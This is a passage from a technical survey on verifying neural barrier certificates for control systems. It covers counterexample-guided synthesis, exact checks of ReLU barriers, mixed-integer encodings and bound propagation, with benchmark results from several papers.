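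Genuine counterexamples do not guarantee that the learner will find a valid certificate either. In the running example, suppose the learner can only choose c in B = x² − c. Candidates with c above about 3.667 are invalid because the state diverges beyond x ≈ 1.915. If the first candidate has c = 3.8 and each counterexample makes the learner halve the distance between c and this threshold, every later candidate is still invalid. More generally, Ratschan notes that there are uncountably many candidates, so ruling them out one at a time may never reach a valid one.

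A margin solves the problem here. Requiring Ḃ ≤ −0.1 near the zero-level set in the loss moves the learner's target to c ≈ 3.55, and halving the distance to that target each round gives a valid candidate after two rounds. To rule out as many candidates as possible in each round, Ratschan's method chooses parameters near the centre of the set that fits the data so far and looks for the counterexample with the largest violation.

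The loop also cannot succeed if no network of the chosen size and activation is a certificate, and it does not detect this. Edwards and colleagues stop after 25 rounds for most properties and count the run as a failure.

### The 2020 experiment

Peruffo and colleagues tested their method on eight benchmarks, using a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. None of the systems has a neural controller, so the only network in the formulas is the barrier. dReal checked the first four benchmarks and Z3 checked the others. The times below are totals over all iterations.

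| Benchmark | State variables | Initial samples | Iterations | Training | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 500 | 1 | 27.2 s | 0.04 s |
| Exponential | 2 | 500 | 2 | 13.9 s | 0.01 s |
| Obstacle | 3 | 500 | 1 | 19.6 s | 0.01 s |
| Polynomial | 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 64.3 s | 0.02 s |
| Hybrid | 2 | 500 | 8 | 9.0 s | 15.5 s |
| 4 variables | 4 | 1,000 | 2 | 76.8 s | 0.17 s |
| 6 variables | 6 | 1,000 | 2 | 74.9 s | 1.30 s |
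| 8 variables | 8 | 1,000 | 2 | 95.8 s | 74.6 s |

The method found a certificate for every benchmark, including the three for which SOSTOOLS found no candidate. Peruffo and colleagues ran each benchmark 100 times with different random seeds and report that the method consistently succeeded. The number of iterations varied only for the hybrid system, where it ranged from 1 to 10 and averaged 1.9.

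Checking time rises with the number of variables, by a factor of almost 60 from six variables to eight. In the repeated runs, a single check of the eight-variable system took 9 to 52 seconds, with an average of 32 seconds.

The eight-variable benchmark is easier than its size suggests. The system is linear and the barrier network has linear activations, so B and Ḃ are both linear functions of the state plus a constant. Checking the derivative condition then only requires the maximum of a linear function over a slice of a ball, which has an explicit formula. Z3 still needed about half a minute, which suggests that nonlinear systems of the same size would be much harder.

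With the sets as printed, the domain also contains no unsafe states. The unsafe ball is centred 5.66 from the origin, while the domain is a ball of radius 4 according to the text and 2 according to the formula. The theorem only covers trajectories that stay in the domain, so the safety claim would be true without any certificate.

### Comparison with training on a fixed grid

Peruffo and colleagues compare their method with the one in *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks* (2020), by Hengjun Zhao and colleagues, which trains a network on a uniform grid of samples and checks it once at the end. If the check fails, training starts again on the same data. Zhao's method covers only the first four benchmarks.

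| Benchmark | Samples | Training (rerun) | Checking (copied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 65,000 | 54.9 s | 20.8 s |
| Exponential | 65,000 | 234.0 s | 11.3 s |
| Obstacle | 2,097,000 | 3,165.3 s | 1,003.3 s |
| Polynomial | 65,000 | 1,731.0 s | 635.3 s |

Peruffo and colleagues ran the older method's code themselves, so the training times can be compared. Their own method trained between 2 and 160 times faster. The published code did not include the verification step, so they copied the older method's verification times from the earlier paper. Those times were measured on a much more powerful computer, which favours the older method.

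These results support the claim that the new method is faster, but not that counterexamples are the reason. The Darboux and obstacle benchmarks needed only one iteration, so the learner never received a counterexample. Yet the obstacle benchmark shows the largest gap in both training and checking time. That gap more likely comes from the much smaller data set and the use of an explicit polynomial of degree 2 as the barrier. The paper doesn't include an experiment that uses the same network with and without counterexamples, which could separate these effects.

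### Verifying a given neural controller

*Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) had already applied such a loop to a system with a neural controller. Its barrier is a quadratic function W minus a constant ℓ rather than a network, and the learner is a linear program.

The method first simulates the closed loop from random states. It then solves a linear program for coefficients that make W positive and decreasing along the simulated trajectories, and uses dReal to search the domain outside the initial set for a state where W does not decrease. If dReal returns one, the method simulates from that state, adds the trajectory to the data and solves the linear program again.

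Once dReal returns "unsat", the method chooses ℓ so that the region W ≤ ℓ contains the initial set and excludes the unsafe set. Two more queries check this, and if either fails, a binary search tries other values of ℓ. The derivative of W − ℓ does not depend on ℓ, so the method need not repeat the slow derivative check.

The case study is a car that moves at constant speed and follows a straight path. Its state is its distance from the path and its angle to the path. The controller has one hidden layer of tanh neurons, and Tuncali and colleagues report proofs for networks with up to a thousand neurons.

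This is possible because dReal only splits boxes in the two state variables. More neurons make the formula longer but add no variables. However, each box takes longer to evaluate, and the interval bounds can loosen so that dReal has to split further. A recurrent controller would be harder, since its internal memory adds state variables. Tuncali and colleagues also warn that they have not tried the method on real designs, which would bring problems of scale.

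### Training the controller and the barrier together

If the closed loop is unsafe, no barrier certificate exists, so training that only changes B cannot succeed. For example, if the plant from the running example, ẋ = x + u, has the weaker controller u = −0.5·tanh(x), then ẋ = x − 0.5·tanh(x) is positive for every positive x, so a positive initial state grows until it is unsafe.

The derivative loss can also train the controller, because Ḃ = ∇B·f(x, π(x)) depends on both B and π. With u = −w·tanh(x) and B = x² − 1, the derivative at x = 1 is 2(1 − w·tanh(1)), which falls as w increases and is negative once w exceeds about 1.31. Gradient descent can therefore fix a violation by moving the barrier or strengthening the controller.

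*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* trains both networks this way using its tool, nncontroller. The controller has five ReLU neurons, and the barrier has ten neurons with a smoothed ReLU. Like dReal, the solver iSAT3 uses intervals. To speed up the solver, the tool replaces the smoothed activation and its derivative with piecewise linear functions and interval error bounds.

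If the check fails, the tool increases the margins ε in the loss and continues training the existing networks, rather than training on counterexamples. For the car-following problem, the first pair of networks was trained without margins and failed the check. Raising ε₃ to 0.01 was enough for the next pair to pass.

A larger margin on Ḃ is not always enough. If f is large, Ḃ can be very negative even when ∇B and f are only slightly more than 90 degrees apart. For example, if f has length 100, ∇B has length 1 and the angle is 91 degrees, Ḃ is about −1.7. An approximation error that turns ∇B 2 degrees towards f makes it +1.7. The tool therefore adds a loss term for Ḃ divided by the lengths of both vectors, which depends only on the angle. Ratschan's search for counterexamples uses the same normalisation.

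| System | State variables | Training (average of five runs) | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a path | 2 | 26 s | 8 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 219 s | 15 s |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 219 s | 5 s |
| Bicycle steering | 3 | 766 s | 1,345 s |
| Academic example | 3 | 891 s | 6,071 s |

The networks have the same number of hidden neurons in all five cases, but checking takes at least 88 times as long with three state variables as with two. The systems also differ in other ways, so the extra variable may not account for the whole increase.

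A certified controller can still perform badly. The first certified car controller kept the car within the allowed distance of 5 but left it far from the path, because the barrier conditions don't require it to stay any closer. The paper adds loss terms that encourage the car to settle on the path. With those terms, the controller performed about as well as a standard linear controller. The paper also limits the control input by ending the network with a function that clips its output.

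Edwards and colleagues also train controllers and certificates together, and they do feed counterexamples back into training. Their controllers are linear except for one tanh controller, for a safety problem with three state variables. Synthesis for that problem succeeded in nine of ten runs and took 12 seconds on average.

### How far SMT checking scales

Eight state variables remained near the limit for some time after the 2020 benchmark. The largest safety benchmark of Edwards and colleagues in 2023 also had eight, and its barrier used linear activations. The loop succeeded in seven of ten runs and took 52 seconds on average, including 33 for training. Edwards and colleagues state that SMT solving for nonlinear real arithmetic generally scales poorly with dimension, and that every method based on it shares this problem.

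Much of this is because the solver splits the domain into boxes, and the number of boxes can grow as fast with the number of variables as the size of the grids used to bound a surrogate's error. Large margins reduce the number of boxes because the solver can discard large boxes early.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the loop to new settings without removing this limit. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) derives a model of an unknown discrete-time system from a single recorded trajectory, then trains a neural barrier against an SMT solver. Its k-inductive condition yields certificates where the ordinary condition fails. According to the paper, the loop's scalability limits remain, and another verification method, such as the sample-based scenario approach, could replace the solver.

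The learner can also be a language model. In *BarrierBench* (2025), the model proposes a formula for B, and the verifier returns the violated conditions and counterexamples for the model to use in its next attempt. The system also stores earlier certificates and retrieves them for similar problems. It chooses a solver based on the functions in the formula and sometimes replaces a function with its Taylor approximation. This replacement is sound only with a bound on the remainder, because otherwise the solver proves the conditions for a different system.

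The solver's running time is not negligible even when it handles only part of the check. Ren and colleagues verify ReLU barriers one linear piece at a time, using numerical optimisation first and dReal only for the cases that remain. Whenever dReal was needed, it took longer than the optimisation, but listing the pieces took longer than both together.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues avoid the separate solver by training on whole sets of states. The largest systems in this literature are also certified without SMT. Alavi and colleagues certify an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables, but their method applies only to monotone discrete-time systems, in which a larger state always leads to a larger next state. The method also requires unsafe sets to be closed upwards, meaning that every state larger than an unsafe one is unsafe.

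## Exact checks of ReLU barriers in continuous time

dReal splits the state space into boxes and makes no use of the structure of a ReLU network. Each combination of neurons that are on or off, known as an activation pattern, holds on a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, and there the network is a linear function plus a constant. Within one region ∇B is a constant vector w, and the states with B = 0 form a flat piece. An exact method lists the regions that the boundary of the set B ≤ 0 passes through and checks the derivative condition on each flat piece. The difficulty lies where regions meet, because B can have a kink there and then has no gradient.

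### What goes wrong at a kink

Some verifiers assign ReLU a gradient at its kink by convention. They take its derivative to be the Heaviside step function, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, with a fixed value at 0. Suppose that this value is 0. For the system ẋ = 1 with initial state −1 and unsafe state 1, the function B = ReLU(x) is 0 for every x ≤ 0, including the initial state, and 1 at the unsafe state. The convention makes its Lie derivative 0 for every x ≤ 0, including at the kink. The non-strict derivative condition therefore holds, but the state crosses into B > 0 after 1 time unit. The x³ example failed in a similar way, because its slope is 0 where the trajectory crosses.

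Ren and colleagues exclude this case with a regularity assumption. With the signs used here, the region B ≤ 0 must have exactly the states where B = 0 as its boundary and those where B < 0 as its interior. The region must also equal the closure of its interior, so it cannot contain isolated points or stray lines. ReLU(x) violates the assumption because it is 0 on a whole half-line, and every network that ends in a ReLU violates it because its output is never negative.

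The assumption alone does not make the convention safe. For the same system, consider

B = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1.

This function equals x for x ≥ −1 and 2x + 1 below that, so it satisfies the regularity assumption. At x = 0 the first two neurons have input 0. The convention gives both a slope of 0, so the computed gradient is −1. With this gradient, even the strict derivative condition holds, although B actually rises at rate 1 along the trajectory. The example needs two neurons that switch at exactly the same place, which training would produce only by coincidence, so the practical risk is probably small. A proof still has to rule out such cases.

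Ren and colleagues object that the theorem for smooth barriers requires a continuously differentiable B, and no choice of ReLU derivative at 0 makes B continuously differentiable. They name two earlier verifiers that rely on such a choice, one using mixed-integer programming and the other bound propagation. A verifier can avoid the problem by allowing every slope between 0 and 1 for a neuron whose sign it cannot determine, as *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) does.

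### Tangent cones at corners

The tangent-cone theorem does not require a gradient, only that f(x) never point out of the set at a boundary point. On a flat piece of the boundary, the tangent cone consists of the directions v with w·v ≤ 0 for a single vector w, but at a corner it depends on several such vectors.

The diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1 is the region B ≤ 0 for B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, a network with four neurons. At its top corner, (0, 1), a velocity v keeps the state inside only if v₁ + v₂ ≤ 0 (for the right edge) and −v₁ + v₂ ≤ 0 (for the left edge). Zhang and colleagues combine this diamond with the plant ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂. Along each edge, u has coefficient 1 or −1 in the Lie derivative, so if u is unbounded, some input always makes the derivative negative. At the corner, the velocity is (u, 5), and the two inequalities require u ≤ −5 and u ≥ 5. No input satisfies both, and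 every state in the diamond with x₂ > 0.2 moves upward until it leaves. A check that skips the kinks because they make up a negligible part of the boundary would accept this B.

Corners can also point inwards. Let B = min(x₁, x₂), which equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The set where B ≤ 0 covers three quarters of the plane and has an inward corner at the origin, where two versions of the tangent cone differ. The Bouligand cone contains the directions in which a point starting at the corner can move and stay in the set, such as (1, −1), which leads into the lower right quadrant. The Clarke cone contains only directions that also work from every nearby point of the set. Moving from (0, 0.1) in the direction (1, −1) leaves the set, so the Clarke cone excludes that direction and contains only those with v₁ ≤ 0 and v₂ ≤ 0.

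For locally Lipschitz dynamics, a proof may use either cone if it checks every boundary point. If the velocity at the origin is (1, −1), it is almost the same at (0, 0.001), where the boundary is flat and the velocity lies outside both cones. In the same way, a violation of the Clarke condition at any corner implies a violation on a nearby flat piece.

### Two exact conditions

Zhang and colleagues' condition from 2023 uses the Bouligand cone. At each state x with B(x) = 0, at least one of the regions that meet at x must satisfy two requirements:

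- The velocity does not lead out of the region. If a neuron's input is exactly 0 at x, that input must not fall if the region's pattern counts the neuron as on, and must not rise if the pattern counts it as off.
- w·f(x) ≤ 0, where w is the gradient of B in that region. (Their paper requires ≥ 0, because its barrier is positive on the safe side.)

A verifier must therefore examine each region on the boundary and also the groups of regions that share a boundary point.

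Ren and colleagues use the Clarke cone. Their sign convention is also reversed. They need one inequality for each full-dimensional region that the boundary either cuts through or follows along a whole face: w·f(x) ≤ 0 at every state x of the region with B(x) = 0. They prove that, under the regularity assumption, the set B ≤ 0 is forward invariant if and only if all these inequalities hold. The theorem covers every continuous piecewise linear function, including networks with leaky ReLU activations.

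Ren and colleagues' condition needs no separate treatment of intersections, because each region that meets at a corner contributes its own inequality there. If ten regions share a boundary point, they form 1,023 groups, but the condition requires at most ten inequalities. The 2023 condition may involve fewer than 1,023 groups, because it applies only to those that contain every region meeting at some point.

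The check must exclude regions that the boundary touches only at a corner. For example, the function B = |x₁| + 0.5·ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) is at most 0 on the wedge x₂ ≤ −|x₁|, which opens downwards from the origin. Under the constant velocity f = (1, −1), which is parallel to the wedge's right edge, no trajectory leaves the wedge. The upper right quadrant touches the wedge only at its tip, and the gradient of B there is w = (1, 0.5). This gives w·f = 0.5, so requiring w·f ≤ 0 in this quadrant would reject a valid certificate.

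A condition on the Clarke generalised gradient has this drawback. *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) defines this gradient as the set of all weighted averages of the limits of nearby gradients, which includes (1, 0.5) at the tip of the wedge. The generalised gradient is still useful for barriers that are not piecewise linear, since B only has to be locally Lipschitz, as in *Nonconvex Obstacle Avoidance using Efficient Sampling-Based Distance Functions* (2025).

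The implementation of the 2023 condition has a similar weakness. The condition's inequality for a single region applies only to states in the region's interior, but numerical optimisers cannot enforce strict inequalities, so the program also includes the region's faces. Ren and colleagues point out that this makes the check sufficient but not necessary, so a certificate that fails it may still be valid.

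When the system has an input, the 2023 condition allows a different input at each boundary state, so it tests whether B is a control barrier function. Ren and colleagues' condition instead applies to a closed loop with a fixed controller. For the diamond, it detects the failure on the edges near the top corner under any continuous controller.

Zhang and colleagues describe a 32-neuron barrier for an aircraft avoiding an obstacle. dReal rejected the barrier for the controller used in training. At the state dReal returned, B was about −0.003 and rising at a rate of 1.30, although it would have fallen slightly with zero input. They present the rejection as a false negative. That is right if B is treated as a control barrier function, but the rejection was correct for the closed loop with that controller, because the state was about to leave the region.

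### Listing the boundary regions

One of Ren and colleagues' benchmarks, Arch3, is the system

ẋ₁ = x₁ − x₁³ + x₂ − x₁x₂², ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₂ − x₁²x₂ − x₂³.

Every trajectory that starts away from the origin spirals towards the unit circle. The initial set is a disc of radius 0.2 around the origin, and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around (3, 3). The diamond barrier B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 2 is simple enough that the reader can follow the algorithm by hand.

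1. **Find a first region.** The algorithm picks one state with B < 0 and one with B > 0 and repeatedly halves the segment between them. Starting from (0.1, 0.1) and (3, 3), it closes in on (1, 1). Interval bounds on a tiny box around the last two states show that the neurons ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) are on and the other two are off, so the first region is the upper right quadrant. If the bounds leave some neurons undecided, the algorithm tries both settings.
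2. **Spread to the neighbours.** For each face of the region, a linear program looks for a state on that face with B = 0. On the face x₁ = 0 it finds (0, 2), where ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁) both have input 0, so four patterns are possible. Further linear programs compute the dimension of the part of each region where B = 0, which must be one less than the number of state variables. Two of the patterns describe only the line x₁ = 0 and fail this test. The other two are the upper right quadrant and its neighbour, the upper left. The algorithm repeats this step until it finds no new regions, which gives four in this example.
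3. **Check each region.** An optimiser searches each flat piece for the largest value of w·f(x). A single positive value refutes the certificate, even if the optimiser has missed the true maximum. For a linear system the problem is a linear program, which settles the question exactly. Otherwise, if the optimiser finds no violation, dReal searches for one, and "unsat" in every region completes the proof. A "δ-sat" answer would leave the matter open because of dReal's tolerance.

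In the upper right quadrant, w = (1, 1), and the largest Lie derivative on the edge is −1.75, at (0.75, 1.25). The system is unchanged by a quarter turn, so the other three edges give the same value, and B is a barrier certificate. The function for the smaller diamond, B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1.5, is not a barrier certificate. Its Lie derivative is negative at every corner and at the midpoint of every edge, but about +0.15 at (0.417, 1.083).

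The algorithm checks that no initial state lies on the boundary and that one initial state has B < 0. If both hold, the whole initial set lies inside the region, because the set is connected (all in one piece). The algorithm checks in the same way that the unsafe set lies entirely outside the region.

Step 2 finds every boundary region only if the boundary of the set B ≤ 0 is connected, which Ren and colleagues state as an assumption of their theorem. A badly trained network can violate this assumption. Suppose B is also positive on a small island around (0.75, 0.75). Bisection between (0, 0) and (3, 3) finds B positive at (1.5, 1.5), positive at (0.75, 0.75) and negative at (0.375, 0.375), and ends at the edge of the island. The algorithm then follows the island's edge and never reaches the outer boundary. If no trajectory enters the island, the check passes, even if trajectories escape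 through the outer boundary.

The published algorithm doesn't test the assumption. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 method doesn't need it, because it covers the whole domain with a grid of boxes and keeps every box in which bounds on B allow the value 0. But the grid grows quickly with the number of state variables.

### Twenty-four certificates

Ren and colleagues tested 24 candidate networks on four systems. The networks came from Hengjun Zhao's earlier method, which trains on a fixed grid of samples. The table gives the range over the networks for each system.

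| System | State variables | Candidates | Neurons | Boundary regions | Time | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 7 | 32–192 | 48–348 | 4–774 s | 5 | 2 |
| Complex | 3 | 6 | 32–192 | 168–15,558 | 5–19,686 s | 5 | 1 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 7 | 16–48 | 246–11,522 | 8–22,571 s | 5 | 2 |
| Decay | 6 | 4 | 16–24 | 687–7,728 | 348–31,113 s | 2 | 2 |

In total, the method proved 17 certificates and refuted 7, leaving no case undecided. The longest run took more than eight and a half hours. All seven refuted candidates violate the derivative condition. The other 17 satisfy it, along with the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets.

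The 2023 method proved five of these certificates, all for Arch3. It finished without an answer on 13 candidates and ran out of memory on the remaining six. Where both methods finished, the older one was slower by a factor of up to 30, except on an Arch3 network with 128 neurons, where it took 198 seconds and the new method took 205. Ren and colleagues add that the 2023 method's five proofs are reliable only if the optimiser found the true optimum of every nonlinear problem, which is hard to confirm.

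They also describe their method as the first that can falsify ReLU barrier certificates. This is true of the derivative condition, but in 2023 Zhang and colleagues had already detected barriers that failed on the unsafe set, in two networks whose training they had stopped after three and five epochs.

The refutations show that training alone often produces invalid certificates, even for easy problems. All four systems are safe. In Decay, every state moves straight towards the origin, so x₁² + … + x₆² − 1 is a barrier certificate with a one-line proof, but the method needed over eight hours to refute a 24-neuron network for the same system. The benchmarks therefore measure how much computation it takes to check a ReLU network, not how hard the safety problem is. None of the four systems has a controller. The theorem covers ReLU and tanh controllers, but with a controller the optimiser and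 dReal would have to handle a second network in each region.

For the 24-neuron Decay network, listing the regions took 31,100 seconds, and the optimiser's search for a violation took 13 seconds. One violating state is enough to reject the candidate barrier, so checking each region as soon as it was found could have ended the run earlier. For the smallest Decay network, dReal took 183 seconds, while listing the 687 regions took 46 seconds.

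Listing also slows down as the network grows. From the Decay network with two layers of 10 neurons to the one with two layers of 12, the number of regions rises by a factor of 2.5 and the listing time by a factor of 16. The main result reduces how many cases a verifier must consider, but each case can still take a lot of computation. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues listed 207,405 regions for a spacecraft barrier with six state variables in about 12,100 seconds, or 0.06 seconds per region. The largest Decay network needed about 4 seconds per region. This comparison is rough because the systems and computers differ, but it suggests that the newer implementation could be made faster.

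Verification that exploits the linear regions of a ReLU network can handle larger barriers than giving the whole network to a solver. On a system with two state variables, Zhang and colleagues verified a barrier with one layer of 1,024 neurons in 108 seconds. dReal was slightly faster at 20 neurons, but it exceeded three hours for every single-layer network with 64 or more. They also trained ReLU, sigmoid and tanh barriers, all with two layers of 32 neurons. Their method verified the ReLU networks in 15 seconds for the two-variable system and 273 seconds for the obstacle problem, while dReal and Z3 did not finish within three hours for the sigmoid and tanh networks. The certified regions had comparable volumes, so on these problems using ReLU made the proof possible with little loss of volume.

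### Training networks with fewer boundary regions

The amount of computation depends on how many regions the boundary crosses, which training can influence. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, add a loss term that penalises differences between activation patterns near the boundary. An activation pattern is a list of zeros and ones and has no useful gradient, so they replace each entry with the steep sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−kz)), where z is the neuron's input. With k = 10, inputs of 0.5 and −0.5 become 0.993 and 0.007, which gives a large penalty, while inputs of 0.5 and 1 both become nearly 1, which gives almost none.

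The term applies to samples where |B| is small and compares only samples within the same cluster. This lets the boundary have a few large faces that point in different directions. Forcing one activation pattern on the whole boundary would make it a single flat piece, which cannot enclose a bounded region.

SEEV combines this training with a counterexample loop like those used with SMT solvers. Its verifier lists the boundary regions by breadth-first search and first tries a linear over-approximation of the condition in each one. It solves the exact nonlinear problem only where that test fails, so the result is still exact. The paper reports much faster verification without a loss in barrier quality. SEEV uses the 2023 condition, so it still has to check intersections of regions. For a fixed closed loop, Ren and colleagues' later theorem makes that step unnecessary.

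*Replacing K-infinity Function with Leaky ReLU in Barrier Function Design* (2025) considers dynamics built from ReLU networks, which are also piecewise affine. On a bounded cell where both B and the dynamics are affine, the Lie derivative of B is affine too, so its maximum lies at a vertex. Evaluating the derivative at the vertices then replaces both the optimiser and dReal.

The method also replaces λB in the exponential condition Ḃ ≤ λB with a leaky ReLU function of B, which has one slope where B is positive and another where B is negative. States inside and outside the region can therefore have different values of λ. The condition applies throughout the domain, however, so the check must cover all cells, not only those on the boundary.

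Different factors produce different forward invariant sets. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) certifies their union instead of choosing one. For a fixed closed loop, the union is forward invariant because each trajectory stays in the set where it starts. With the sign convention used here, the union is the region where the smallest of the barrier functions is at most 0. It is at least as large as the best single set, and forming it requires no further optimisation.

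## Mixed-integer and bound-propagation checks in discrete time

The discrete-time barrier condition contains no gradient, so the kinks that complicate ReLU barriers in continuous time are not a problem. The condition requires that B(x) ≤ 0 implies B(x⁺) ≤ 0, where x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) is the next state. A verifier can combine the controller, the plant and two copies of the certificate into one network that takes x and outputs both B(x) and B(x⁺). A violation is then an input for which the first output is at most 0 and the second is positive. However, the verifier must check the condition throughout the region B ≤ 0, not only on the linear pieces along the boundary.

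A forward Euler step of 0.1 turns the running example ẋ = x + u into x⁺ = x + 0.1(x + u). Suppose the controller is u = −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) and the certificate is B = |x| − 1, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1. The controller simplifies to u = −2x, so x⁺ = 0.9x, and B(x⁺) is at most −0.1 for every x between −1 and 1. A trained network rarely simplifies like this, so a verifier has to bound B(x⁺) by analyzing the individual neurons.

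### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

A mixed-integer program maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and some of its variables may only take the values 0 and 1. To encode y = ReLU(z), the program needs bounds l and h such that l ≤ z ≤ h. If l < 0 < h, one binary variable δ describes the neuron exactly:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z;
- y ≤ h·δ;
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

With δ = 1, the last line becomes y ≤ z, so y = z. With δ = 0, the second line becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. A neuron with l ≥ 0 always passes its input on, and one with h ≤ 0 always outputs 0, so neither needs a binary variable.

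The whole condition fits into one program. It maximises B(x⁺) subject to these constraints:

1. x lies in the domain, a box.
2. u is the output of the controller's layers at x.
3. x⁺ = f(x, u), where f is linear or piecewise linear.
4. The certificate's layers at x give B(x) ≤ 0.
5. The certificate's layers at x⁺ give B(x⁺).

If the maximum is at most 0, the condition holds. Otherwise the maximising x is a counterexample, which a learner can train on. The conditions on the initial and unsafe sets give smaller programs, each with one copy of the certificate.

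A further check must show that x⁺ stays in the domain whenever B(x) ≤ 0, since the program covers only steps that start inside the domain. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) builds this requirement into its condition.

A solver starts by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then allow every point (z, y) in a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (h, h). With l = −1 and h = 1, y can be as large as 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. With l = −10 and h = 10, it can be as large as 5. Tighter bounds shrink these triangles and can also show that some neurons are always active or always inactive.

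In the example, suppose the solver starts with only the bounds −1.3 ≤ x⁺ ≤ 1.3. The relaxed program then gives a maximum of 0.3 for B(x⁺), which is too high to prove that B(x⁺) ≤ 0. The solver next fixes the binary variables for the neurons ReLU(x⁺) and ReLU(−x⁺) in the second copy of B. The largest maximum across the four resulting cases is −0.1, which proves the inequality even with the controller's two neurons still relaxed.

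In the worst case, the solver has to try every on-off combination of the undecided neurons. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* that deciding such questions for piecewise linear networks is NP-complete. Their controller has 40 hidden neurons and their certificate has 60. The composed network contains the controller once and the certificate twice, so it has 160 hidden neurons and about 10⁴⁸ combinations. The K-inductive condition with K = 2 would need two copies of the controller and three of the certificate, or 260 neurons.

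### Interval and linear bounds

Bound propagation replaces the exact program with a quick calculation of guaranteed bounds. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, goes through the network one operation at a time and computes each operation's output range from its input ranges. In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so both controller neurons output values in [0, 1] and u lies in [−2, 2]. Then x + u lies in [−3, 3] and x⁺ in [−1.3, 1.3], so B(x⁺) ≤ 0.3.

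This bound is loose because the calculation treats x and u as independent. It allows x = 1 together with u = 2, although the controller outputs −2 at x = 1. Splitting the interval at 0 helps only partly, because on [0, 1] u lies in [−2, 0], so x⁺ is at most 1.1 and B(x⁺) at most 0.1. A further split at 0.5 lowers the bound to exactly 0, and one more split makes it negative.

Linear bound propagation bounds each quantity with linear functions of x instead of constants, so it keeps the dependence on x. On [0, 1], ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so u = −2x and x⁺ = 0.9x. The two terms in x partly cancel, which cannot happen with interval bounds. Since x⁺ lies in [0, 0.9], B(x⁺) = 0.9x − 1 ≤ −0.1. By symmetry, the same bound holds on [−1, 0], which completes the proof with two pieces.

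For an undecided neuron, with l < 0 < h, the method needs a line above the ReLU and a line below it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give them as

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h·(z − l)/(h − l),

where α may be any number between 0 and 1. The upper line is the long side of the triangle in the relaxed mixed-integer program.

The choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. On the unsplit interval [−1, 1], these lines give x⁺ ≤ 0.1 + (1 − 0.2α)·x and a mirror-image lower bound, which together imply B(x⁺) ≤ 0.1 − 0.2α. This bound is 0.1 when α = 0, which is inconclusive, but −0.1 when α = 1, so the proof succeeds without a split. The best slope differs between neurons, so a variant called α-CROWN uses optimisation to search for good slopes.

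For a larger network, the calculation works backwards, starting with the output as a linear function of the last layer. It replaces each ReLU by one of its two bounding lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. Then it substitutes the weights of the previous layer and repeats until only x remains. The result is a linear function of x, and its maximum over a box follows from the signs of its coefficients.

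The lines require bounds l and h on every neuron's input. Of the simple ways to compute these bounds, running the same backward calculation with each neuron as the output gives the tightest ones. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, so a graphics processor can handle very many boxes at once. Continuous-time checks also need bounds on ∇B, and *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* extends the method to compute them.

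### Branch and bound on the state space

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It first uses gradient steps to look for a violating state. If it finds none, it bounds the condition over the whole domain. If the bound on a box is inconclusive, it splits that box in two and bounds each half, repeating until every box passes, it finds a violation or the time limit expires.

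The verifier takes boxes as input, but the region B ≤ 0 is rarely a box. Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the implication to require that B(x) > 0 or B(x⁺) ≤ 0 at every state x in the domain. A box passes if the bounds prove one of these inequalities for the whole box.

In the same example on the domain |x| ≤ 2, x⁺ is at most 0.99 on the box [0, 1.1], so B(x⁺) ≤ −0.01 and the second part holds. On [1.1, 2], B(x) is at least 0.1 and the first part holds. A verifier that always halves its boxes cannot split at 1.1, so it needs more splits. It halves [1, 2] four times toward the lower end before the piece [1, 1.0625] passes. The domain ends up in 12 boxes, with most of the splits near the edge of the region.

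With several state variables, the verifier also has to choose which side of a box to split. Li and colleagues usually multiply each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and cut the side with the largest product, rather than simply the longest side. If B(x⁺) is ten times as sensitive to a vehicle's angle as to its position, this rule splits a range of 0.2 in the angle before a range of 1 in the position.

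Branch and bound on the inputs may never finish if the certificate has no margin. Suppose the closed loop is x⁺ = x, for which B = |x| − 1 is a valid certificate. On a box [1, 1 + r], B(x) is 0 at x = 1 and B(x⁺) reaches r. However small r is, it is therefore false that B(x) > 0 on the whole box and false that B(x⁺) ≤ 0 on the whole box, so the box must be split again. The mixed-integer program maximizes B(x⁺) subject to B(x) ≤ 0 and finds that the maximum is 0. α,β-CROWN can also use its β component to split on the sign of a neuron's input, which makes the number of cases finite for ReLU networks.

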